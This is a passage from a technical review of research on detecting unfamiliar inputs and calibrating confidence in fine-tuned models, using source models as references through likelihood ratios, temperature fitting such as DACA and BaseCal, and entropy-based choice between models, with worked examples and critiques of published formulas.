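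Nearest-neighbour distances allow a direct comparison with the untuned source model, which detected unfamiliar pictures better than the fully fine-tuned model only when fine-tuning data were scarce. On the ImageNet task, the source model's AUROC was about 86%. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 76.0% with two pictures per class but raised it to 90.4% with all the data. On CIFAR-100, where the unfamiliar pictures differed mainly in their classes, full fine-tuning on all the data raised the AUROC from about 71% to 84.2%.

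The two sets of features also complemented each other. When Dong and colleagues joined the source and target features into one list and trained a new head on it, the average AUROC over six scores in the two-picture ImageNet test rose from 73.6% to 81.1%.

### The likelihood ratio between two language models

Generative language models offer another way to use both models. Each assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its probabilities for the successive pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues compare the probabilities from the source and target models. In logarithms, with higher values meaning more familiar, the score is

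$$R(x) = \log p_{\text{target}}(x) - \log p_{\text{source}}(x)$$

The paper puts the source model on top of the ratio, so there a high value means unfamiliar. The ranking is otherwise the same.

Take a model fine-tuned on legal documents, and two texts with these log-likelihoods:

| Text | Target model | Source model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a clause from a contract | −100 | −120 | 20 |
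| B, an everyday remark | −95 | −90 | −5 |

The ratio identifies A as the more familiar text, because fine-tuning made A much more likely and B less likely. The target model's likelihood alone would suggest B, since the model assigns it about 150 times the probability of A, but B is easy for any language model to predict.

The method is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best score for telling two populations apart is the ratio of an input's probabilities under each. The target model estimates a text's probability under the fine-tuning distribution, and the source model approximates its probability under the distribution of all other text. How well the ratio works depends on how good that approximation is.

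Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of language models from 2023. These are the AUROCs for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
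| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that likelihood ranked nearly every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the wrong way round. Every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short film reviews look more likely than long newsgroup posts. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SST-2 to 0.992 but lower it on IMDB to 0.245, and a developer would not know in advance which kind of input to expect. Dividing by the source model's probability largely removes the effect of length, because length lowers both probabilities.

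The ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which make it unlike the ordinary language that the source model represents. When the fine-tuning data have labels, an earlier method that uses them is competitive with the ratio, reaching 0.982 on CLINC150.

Short questions were harder to classify. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, calculated what share of the 50 states have them and answered "30". The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.13 for separating such general yes-or-no questions from mathematical ones. Computing it on the answer alone raised this to 0.61, and using the answer's probability given the question raised it to 0.75. But for a model fine-tuned on law, these two versions scored 0.89 and 0.13.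 Of the four versions tested, only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all six pairings of these two models with three sets of general questions.

### Tests on newer models

Newer source models detect unfamiliar inputs better without any fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested two model families from 2025, DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for language. The detection method used a Mahalanobis distance with one average for all the familiar data, so it needed no labels. In the small-image tests, the pictures were first reduced to the same resolution, which prevents a detector from succeeding by detecting differences in blur.

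The table gives AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3. SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of pictures that resemble ImageNet's but show other classes.

| Source model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against SSB-hard | ImageNet against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A more complex detector, which trains a small generative network on the features, did no better on the largest model. On the ImageNet tests, which used 200 of the dataset's classes, the average difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one, so the source model mattered more than the detector.

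On CLINC150, the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison scored 0.903, and the best fine-tuned BERT scored 0.821. When the familiar texts were SST film reviews, fine-tuned BERT scored higher, at 0.981 against 0.951. These comparisons vary both the model and the training, and Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen3 or DINOv3. Their results are evidence that source models have improved as detectors, but they do not show whether fine-tuning Qwen3 or DINOv3 would help or hurt detection.

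Other recent results are also mixed. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was already a strong detector without fine-tuning, while CLIP failed on some tasks with finely divided classes. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests on the Llama family in which fine-tuning on familiar data improved detection. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) builds a detector from the low-rank update. The detector multiplies each input's internal representation by the update's matrix $A$, draws boxes around the results for the fine-tuning questions, and rejects any input whose result falls outside them. In a test with medical questions, it rejected more questions from other fields than the alternatives, while still accepting most paraphrases of the medical ones.

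Large models still have trouble detecting unfamiliar classes that look like familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, estimated the best result any detector could get from a model's features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. With the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect when the unfamiliar pictures were of classes outside ImageNet. Real detectors did worse because they had no unfamiliar examples from which to work out the best directions in feature space. Choosing the best directions for each test raised the Mahalanobis AUROC of four ImageNet networks by more than ten points on average, but directions that improved detection on one unfamiliar collection could worsen it on another.

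### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still make mistakes if its purpose were to catch wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the right one. A correctly labelled sketch of a beagle is unfamiliar but within the scope, and a misnamed photograph of one is familiar but outside it.

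Guérin and colleagues describe a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 80.4% of the same pictures after a moderate increase in brightness. If the network received 1,000 pictures of each kind, a detector that perfectly recognised the brightened ones would reject them all, blocking 196 wrong answers but also discarding 804 right ones. It would miss the 63 errors on ordinary pictures, about a quarter of all the errors.

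Rejecting an unfamiliar input can be a mistake if its correct label is among the model's classes. Uppaal and colleagues' source model rejected nearly all SST-2 reviews as unlike IMDB reviews, but film reviews in both collections are labelled positive or negative, so the target model could have classified many SST-2 reviews correctly. Li and colleagues found the opposite with BART, a language model trained on MNLI. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI also accepted more than 95% of SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The threshold completely failed to detect the new collection, but SNLI has the same three possible answers as MNLI, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if BART answers it wrongly.

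A network's confidence can also be low because a familiar picture has more than one correct label. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, and Li and colleagues found that confidence and similar scores separated these pictures poorly from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy on familiar classes in altered pictures fell by more than ten points.

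A system can score unfamiliar inputs and likely errors separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another, such as confidence, indicates that the answer is probably right. They count an accepted answer as a failure if the input is unfamiliar or the label is wrong. By this standard, adding the unfamiliarity score helped considerably when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the familiar ones, but only marginally when they were similar.

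## Source confidence as a predictor of the target model's correctness

A system that rejects likely errors needs a confidence score that tracks how often the target model is right. In language models, the target's confidence is usually too high, while the source model's confidence is much closer to the source's accuracy. Two recent methods therefore use the source model to correct the target's confidence.

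Developers usually turn a pre-trained language model into a chatbot through post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and sometimes with rewards for answers that a program can check. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare models before and after post-training. In all four model families they plotted, the target model's confidence was well above its accuracy.

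They also used MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Three source models had an ECE of 4.4% to 9.5% on it, while four post-trained models, including GPT-4o, had 19.8% to 26.6%. The three source models are not the ones the four were trained from. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, ECE was 14.9% after training on example answers, 25.1% after training on preferences, and 25.2% after the final stage, which used checkable answers.

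### Fitting the target's confidence to the source's

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the target's logits by one number, the temperature $\tau$. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the answer. Choosing $\tau$ normally requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead choose the $\tau$ that brings the target's probabilities closest to the source's, which requires only the questions. Their method, called DACA, minimises the average of

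$$\mathcal{L}(\tau;x) = \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{\text{source}} = \hat y_{\text{target}}]\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{\sigma_i(g(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the source's probability for option $i$, $g$ is the list of the target's logits, and $\sigma_i$ is the softmax probability of option $i$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The factor in front is 1 if the two models choose the same option and 0 otherwise, so questions on which they disagree don't affect $\tau$.

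Cases where the two models disagree are dropped because the source's confidence refers to the source's answer. If both models answer B, they are right or wrong together, so the source's confidence applies to both. If the source answers B and the target answers C, a confidence of 0.4 in B is not an estimate of how often C is right.

Suppose the two models answer 100 questions with these results:

| | Questions | Source right | Target right |
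|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Different answers | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 71 |

If the source is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence is 68%. A target whose confidence matches the source's on every question also averages 68%, but it is right 71% of the time, so it is underconfident by three points. The whole gap comes from the 20 disagreements, where the target's accuracy is 55% and the source's is 40%:

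$$0.2 \times (0.55 - 0.40) = 0.03$$

Luo and colleagues state this as a proposition, but the printed formula mistakenly counts the share of disagreements, $\pi$, twice. It multiplies $\pi$ by the difference in accuracy averaged over all questions, which gives 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 in the example. The proof leads to the average over all questions without the factor $\pi$, which is 0.03 in the example and equals $\pi$ times the average over the disagreements.

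The proof also treats ECE as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. The usual ECE takes the gap within each confidence group, so a positive gap in one group cannot cancel a negative gap in another. The corrected formula is therefore a lower bound:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{target}} \;\ge\; \pi\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagreements}}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(\text{source right}) - \mathbb{1}(\text{target right})\bigr]\Bigr|$$

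For example, suppose the source has a confidence of 0.5 on ten of the disagreements and 0.3 on the other ten. The source is calibrated, so it gets five of the first ten right and three of the second ten, while the target gets three of the first ten right and five of the second. Both models get eight right in total, so the bound is zero. But the target is overconfident by two questions in the first group and underconfident by two in the second, so its ECE is 4%.

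### How disagreements raise the temperature

Including the disagreements also distorts the choice of $\tau$. Suppose each question has two options and the target's logits are always 2 and 0, which gives it a confidence of 0.88. When the models agree, the source gives their shared answer a probability of 0.7. A temperature of 2.36 lowers the target's confidence to match.

When the source and target models disagree, the source gives the target's answer a probability of, say, 0.3. No temperature $\tau$ can lower the target's confidence in its own answer below 0.5, so the divergence keeps shrinking as $\tau$ grows. If the models agree four times as often as they disagree, the best single temperature is about 4.1, which lowers the target's confidence on every question to 0.62.

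A second proposition generalises this, stating that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the source gives the target's answer a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This is true for two options but can fail for more. Suppose there are three options, with target logits of 1.9, 2 and −1 and source probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The source gives the target's answer a probability of only 0.15, which is below $1/3$, but the best temperature is about 1.45 because the target's logit for the option the source rates most likely is almost as high as the logit for its own answer. The best temperature is infinite only if the average of the target's logits, weighted by the source's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average.

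The exception does not undermine the method. In two MMLU subjects, Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature to only the disagreements, and it kept rising to a very high value.

Dropping the disagreements also assumes that the source is calibrated on the agreements alone. In the 100-question example, a source with a confidence of 0.68 on every question would be perfectly calibrated overall. But both models are right on 75% of the questions they agree on, so the source's confidence is seven points too low there. On the other questions, 55% of the target's answers are right, so the source's confidence is 13 points too high for them. Agreement can therefore help predict the target's correctness when the source's confidence does not. Ranking the target's answers only by whether the source agrees gives an AUROC of 0.58, while the constant confidence gives 0.5.

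### Results without labelled answers

The table compares DACA with a temperature fitted to labelled answers. Each figure is an ECE in per cent. MathQA contains mathematical word problems.

| Target model | Questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | MMLU | 23.68 | 8.60 | 9.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 16.38 | 8.39 | 8.66 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | MMLU | 12.87 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
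| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | MMLU | 16.20 | 9.47 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MedMCQA | 21.81 | 3.94 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MathQA | 15.19 | 7.49 | 3.02 |

DACA did better than labels on Gemma partly because MMLU has few labelled validation questions in each subject, which makes it hard to fit a separate temperature for each. The remaining ECE of about 8% on MMLU overstates the miscalibration, because it is an average over 57 subjects with only about 246 test questions each. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of around 6% by chance if its confidences were spread evenly over the groups. The model specialised in mathematics is the clearest case in which labels worked much better.

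The reference model does not have to be the target's own source. GPT-4o's pre-trained version is not public, so Luo and colleagues used three smaller pre-trained models from other developers. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B, 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B. The three models rank in the same order by their own calibration, with Gemma the best. The improvement evidently comes from a well-calibrated estimate of how hard the questions are, which an unrelated model can provide. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the target has inherited anything from its source.

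### Scoring the target's answer with the source model

DACA works when both models choose from the same short list. Two models rarely give exactly the same free-form answer, so there would be few agreements to learn from. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, avoid the problem by running the target's answer through the source model. If the target answers question $x$ with the word pieces $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the confidence is the average probability that the source gives to each piece after the ones before it:

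$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{source}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the target answers a question about a symphony with "Ludwig van Beethoven", and each word counts as one piece. The target gives the three pieces probabilities of 0.85, 0.98 and 0.99, an average of 0.94. The source gives them 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99, and the method reports the average of these, 0.75.

The source's probability for the whole answer is the product of the three numbers, which is only 0.28 and lower than their average. After "Ludwig", the remaining pieces are easy to predict, so they raise the average. The score can therefore be too high even when the source model's probability for each piece is accurate.

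The table gives the ECE, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four datasets require free-form answers, which another language model marked as right or wrong.

| Questions | Target's own confidence | Source's score for the same answer | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
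| SQuAD | 52.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the source's score was nearly as well calibrated as the target could be made with labelled data. On SQuAD, it removed less than half the calibration error, and its ECE of 30% is too high to take the score at face value. SQuAD questions refer to particular Wikipedia passages, but the prompt apparently didn't include them, so many questions would have been very hard or ambiguous.

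Tan and colleagues plot the source's calibration on its own free-form answers only for TriviaQA, so it is unclear whether the source was overconfident in its own SQuAD answers or only assigned too much confidence to the target's wrong answers. Either way, good calibration on TriviaQA did not guarantee good calibration on SQuAD.

The method worked better with larger models. On TriviaQA, it reduced ECE from 34.1% to 11.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 20.9% to 4.4% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Its main drawback is that every answer has to go through a second model.

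To avoid running the whole source model on each new answer, Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the target's final features to the source's, using up to 10,000 unlabeled questions. For a new answer, they apply the map to the target's features and pass the result to the source's head. On TriviaQA, this gave Llama an ECE of 3.9%, compared with 3.1% when the whole source model scored the answer. Because scoring uses only the source model's head, the information about each new question has to come from the target's features. Post-training therefore preserves much of the information that the source's calibration depends on, in a form that a linear map can recover, although the target's own head does not use it.

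### Better calibration without better ranking

All these results concern calibration. Deciding which answers to reject depends more on whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Neither paper reports an AUROC, which would measure this.

Both papers show that correction raises the target's accuracy on answers above a fixed confidence threshold. But lowering the confidences can produce this improvement without changing their order. The earlier classifier labelled six dogs correctly with confidence 0.95 and four trucks wrongly with confidence 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 accepts all ten answers, and 60% are right. If there are only two classes, a temperature of 1.7 lowers the confidences to 0.85 and 0.73, so the same threshold accepts only the dogs and accuracy rises to 100%. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the same answers without any correction.

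When each question has two answer options, applying the same temperature to all of them cannot change how the questions rank by confidence. With four options, it can reorder some questions, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other three. Scoring the answers with a different model can change the ranking much more.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It gives some indirect evidence about how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. When two sets of confidence scores for the same answers are about equally well calibrated, the set with the lower Brier score separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

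On TriviaQA, the source's score for Llama's answers had a Brier score of 0.172, and the target's confidence had 0.170 after temperature scaling with labels. Both had a low ECE, so the source's score seems to have improved calibration but not the separation of correct answers from incorrect ones. On MMLU, the Brier scores were 0.147 for the source's score, 0.180 for DACA and 0.202 for the temperature fitted with labels. The ECEs were again similar, so the source's score probably ranked answers better there. One likely reason is that the score is low whenever the source gives another option a higher probability, so it includes information about the models' disagreement that a temperature cannot add.

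### How much confidence carries over from pre-training

If fine-tuning changed confidence in a regular way, a developer could predict the target's confidence from the source's. To examine this, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pre-trained language models with 240 million and one billion parameters on each of nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference material, then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. They recorded each model's average confidence on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

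For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of nine averages. For confidence, the mean correlation was just under 0.7 in the smaller models, reaching 0.87 on common-sense questions and 0.82 on science, but only 0.41 in the larger models. For accuracy, the mean rose from 0.49 in the smaller models to 0.59 in the larger ones. Pre-training was therefore a better guide to accuracy after fine-tuning in the larger models than in the smaller ones, but a worse guide to confidence.

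The correlation that Fan and colleagues report does not establish their conclusion that, for common sense and science, developers can use confidence during pre-training to pick out models that will be well calibrated later. Suppose three source models have average confidences of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and fine-tuning raises each by 0.30. The correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning is then 1, although all three models may have become badly overconfident.

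An average over a benchmark also doesn't show which questions a model is confident about, so the study provides no evidence about ranking. With only nine mixtures, a correlation on a single benchmark must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Confidence that changes without quality

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changes the ranking of a model's own outputs. The experiments cover six models, three tasks (translation, SQuAD questions and school mathematics) and 12 confidence scores, which gives 216 combinations. The paper calls the property it measures calibration, but its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, depends only on order:

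$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

To compute the ratio, one rejects outputs one at a time, least confident first, and plots the average quality of those that remain. AUC is the area under that curve. The ratio is 1 if the score ranks outputs exactly by their true quality, 0 if it does no better than random rejection, and negative if it does worse.

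The ratio fell after fine-tuning in 112 combinations and rose in 104. The fall was statistically significant in 43 combinations and the rise in 47. The paper infers that developers cannot tell in advance whether fine-tuning will make a confidence score better or worse.

That even split is probably misleading. Some of the 12 scores, such as average token probability, are high when the model is confident, while others, such as entropy, are high when it is unsure. An analyst has to reverse the second kind before counting improvements. But the reported changes for entropy are nearly equal in size to those for token probability and opposite in sign. For a small model called BART, the changes for entropy and token probability are −0.208 and 0.209 in translation, −0.638 and 0.626 on SQuAD, and 0.467 and −0.467 in mathematics. This is what one would expect if nobody had reversed the entropy scores,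 in which case many of the 112 declines and 104 improvements have the wrong sign.

Average token probability, which needs no reversal, ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement may be trivial, because a source model's output before fine-tuning is often not an attempt at the task.

The experiments also followed individual test questions from one pass through the fine-tuning data to the next, which gives separate evidence that confidence can change for reasons unrelated to quality. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, token probability rose without any improvement in the answer in 44.9% of the changes, and rose with an improvement in only 8.3%. Fine-tuning therefore tends to raise confidence on most outputs, whether or not they get better.

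On SQuAD and the mathematics questions, *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports a small but statistically significant tendency for the target's confidence to be higher on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. A uniform rise in confidence would damage calibration without changing how answers rank by confidence, but an uneven rise can change the ranking too. Because the target's confidence partly reflects familiarity, it could help a system detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would also be lower for correct answers to unfamiliar questions.

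The source's score does not depend on the fine-tuning data in this way, which is one reason to expect it to be useful outside the fine-tuning distribution. The score still depends on the target's answer.

### Inputs outside the fine-tuning distribution

None of these four studies compares source confidence with target accuracy on inputs known to lie outside the fine-tuning distribution. MMLU, TriviaQA and the other benchmarks contain general questions like those chatbots are meant to answer, and post-training data may well include similar ones.

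Tan and colleagues ran what they call an out-of-domain test, in which they trained their linear map on one collection of questions and used it on another. On average, the map's ECE hardly changed. When they moved a temperature fitted with labels from one collection to another, its ECE rose by about nine points. The experiment shows that the map transfers between collections of factual questions, but not that any of the collections was unfamiliar to the target model.

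Results on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, because a different model can be more accurate where the two disagree. On general benchmarks, post-training tends to improve accuracy, so the target is usually the better model in these cases, and the source's confidence underestimates the target's accuracy. On classes absent from fine-tuning, the source can be better, as it was in Mai and colleagues' tests on renditions and sketches.

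Suppose the source and target models agree on 50 of 100 unfamiliar inputs and are right on 30 of those. On the other 50, the source is right on 25 and the target on five. A perfectly calibrated source has an average confidence of 55%, but the target's accuracy is 35%, so the source's confidence is too high for the target here. The gap of 0.2 is the disagreement rate, 0.5, times the difference in the models' accuracy on the inputs where they disagree, 0.4. A temperature fitted on familiar questions would not correct this, because it was fitted without any information about the new disagreements.

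The choice of source probability also matters. If the target labels the truck photograph "beagle", the source's confidence of 0.84 in its own answer would suggest that the target is correct, but the source gives "beagle" a probability of only 0.11, which correctly suggests an error. The two probabilities are identical when both models give the same answer.

When the source model assigns a low probability to the target's answer, this is a reliable warning of error only on inputs where the source is more accurate than the target. Where fine-tuning has made the target more accurate, a system that relied on this warning would reject correct answers. If the target's classes are new, such as a set of medical diagnoses, the source's head may have no outputs for them, in which case the source cannot assign the answer a probability.

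Agreement between the source and target models is weaker evidence that the target is correct on inputs that neither model was trained on. The target starts from the source's weights, so the two may make the same mistakes. Neyshabur and colleagues found such shared mistakes among models fine-tuned from the same source on chest X-rays.

A direct test would use a source model with a known fine-tuning set and three separate groups of unfamiliar inputs: familiar classes in a new style, classes known only from pre-training, and inputs new to both models. For each input, researchers would record the source's confidence in its own answer, its probability for the target's answer, and whether the target was right. They would then use AUROC and ECE within each group to measure how well each of the two source scores predicts the target's correctness, with the target's own confidence as the baseline.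 Comparing the source with an unrelated model, like the ones Luo and colleagues used for GPT-4o, would show whether the source has any special advantage. OLMo 2, one of the model families in the BaseCal experiments, would suit a text version of this test because its developers have released the training data and the checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

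## Experiments that choose between the two models input by input

If confidence shows which model to trust on a given input, a system that uses the more confident model's prediction should be more accurate than either model alone. For this to work, confidence only has to be higher for the model that is more likely to be right. This is a weaker requirement than calibration, which requires confidence to match the probability of being right.

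Averaging the two models' raw confidences can still give the wrong answer if one model is more overconfident than the other. Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and the target model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the source model gives B a probability of 0.70. The averages are 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, so averaging selects A. If the target model is right much less often than its confidence suggests, calibration might lower its 0.95 to 0.60. The averages would then be 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so averaging would select B.

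With two possible answers, averaging always picks the more confident model's answer. With three or more, it can pick an answer that neither model chose. If the target model gives A a probability of 0.5 and C 0.4, and the source model gives B 0.5 and C 0.4, averaging picks C.

### Calibrating both models before averaging

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, paired a standard model with a "robust" one that usually did better on shifted inputs. They set each model's temperature so that its average confidence equaled its accuracy on data from the fine-tuning distribution, then averaged the two models' probabilities. The method needs no shifted data.

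Across 11 shifts, mean accuracy on shifted inputs was 65.2% for the ordinary models, 72.3% for the robust models and 74.5% for the calibrated averages. On familiar inputs, it was 88.7%, 86.8% and 90.3%, respectively.

The robust model was the source model, from which the ordinary one was fine-tuned, in only three of the 11 shifts. For those three (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S), the robust model was CLIP before fine-tuning and the ordinary one was CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. In four others, including Living-17 and DomainNet, the robust model was a linear probe on the source model's features. The remaining four made the model robust in other ways, such as removing misleading inputs, so they are not direct evidence about source models.

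The three CLIP tests allow a comparison of each model's accuracy with its average confidence after calibration, all in per cent.

| Pictures | Target accuracy | Target confidence | Source accuracy | Source confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 81.7 | 82.1 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 57.8 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-S | 40.5 | 50.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 |

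The more confident model was the more accurate one in every row. The same was true in 10 of the 11 shifts, and in nine of those 10 the more confident model was the robust one. The exception was the shift to satellite data from Africa, where the robust model was about five points more accurate but six points less confident.

Neither model stayed calibrated on shifted inputs. Over these 11 shifts and three artificial ones, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 11.3% for the ordinary models, up from 1.6% on familiar inputs, and 6.8% for the robust ones, up from 2.3%. On sketches, the target's confidence was ten points too high.

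### Why averaging can work without good calibration

Kumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose that both models are calibrated, that all classes are equally common, and that the two models' outputs are independent once the correct label is known. The best way to combine them is then to multiply their probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \text{both outputs}) \propto p_{\text{source}}(y)\; p_{\text{target}}(y)$$

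In the example after calibration, this gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for A and 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 for B, so B has a probability of 0.61. If a shift makes both models overconfident by the same factor, all the logits are too large by that factor. Dividing them by it would change the probabilities but not the winner, so only the relative calibration of the two models matters.

The independence assumption is doubtful for a target model that started from the source's weights. The proof also applies to multiplying the two models' probabilities, whereas the main experiments used averaging, which worked slightly better on shifted inputs.

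Calibration raised the average's accuracy on shifted pictures from 78.7% to 86.1% on DomainNet, but only from 73.1% to 74.7% over all 14 tests. Weighting the two models to maximise accuracy on familiar data did worse, at 72.1%, because the fine-tuned model does better on familiar data. On ImageNet-R, this weighting scored 64.0%, while the source alone scored 77.5%.

Averaging any two models tends to improve accuracy, so Kumar and colleagues also averaged pairs of the same kind. On six of the datasets, averaging two robust models gave 76.2% accuracy on shifted inputs, compared with 76.5% for the mixed pair. The mixed pair had a larger advantage on familiar inputs, with 91.8% against 89.7%. This comparison did not include the CLIP tests, in which the two models differ most.

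The three artificial shifts reversed a misleading pattern in the training data. In one, most waterbirds appeared against water in training and against land in the test. The robust model was more confident on average in all three tests, but the calibrated average was less accurate than the robust model alone. So even when the better model is more confident on average, comparing the models' confidence may not identify the right one for each input.

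### Picking the less uncertain model for each picture

A more direct test is to let one model answer each picture. Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, did this with CLIP models before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. They calibrated both on ImageNet, then used the answer of whichever model had the lower entropy on the picture:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. With two classes, the model with the lower entropy is always the more confident one. With more classes, entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

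The table shows mean percentage accuracy on the five shifted collections used in earlier tests of CLIP. The fixed average uses one weighting, chosen on familiar data, for all pictures.

| CLIP model | Source | Target | Lower-entropy model | Fixed average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.5 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 |

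Choosing by entropy beat the better of the two models by about four to seven points, and on ImageNet it stayed within 0.7 points of the target model. This is the best evidence that comparing the source's confidence with the target's helps decide which one to rely on. Much of the gain comes from using both models, though, since the fixed average scored only 1.1 to 1.4 points lower.

For ViT-B/16, choosing between the two models at random would score 57.0%. If exactly one model were right on 25% of the pictures, choosing by entropy would have to pick the right model on about 82% of those pictures to reach 64.9%. The 25% is an assumption, and a larger share would lower the required success rate.

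Oh and colleagues got better results by using entropy to average the two models' weights separately for each picture. The target's share is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{\exp(-H_{\text{target}}(x))}{\exp(-H_{\text{source}}(x)) + \exp(-H_{\text{target}}(x))}$$

If the target has an entropy of 0.5 and the source 1.5, the target's share is 0.73. This method scored 54.4%, 66.9% and 76.0% on the shifted collections. Building a new network for every picture takes a lot of computation, so the method sorts the pictures into two to five groups with similar shares and builds one network per group. By default, it also adjusts the shares using all the test pictures in a collection at once. A system that receives one picture at a time could not make this adjustment and might score somewhat lower.

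When Oh and colleagues set the shares using the correct labels instead of entropy, the smallest model's accuracy on the shifted collections rose to 60.6%. Using entropy gave about half the improvement over the source model that using the correct labels did.

They also found that the ratio of the two models' entropies was strongly correlated with the ratio of their losses overall, but not on pictures that both models got wrong. Where both are right, the correlation is partly automatic, because the loss on a correct answer is the negative logarithm of the confidence. Where both are wrong, choosing either model gives a wrong answer, so a system that may abstain needs a separate test for whether to accept the chosen answer.

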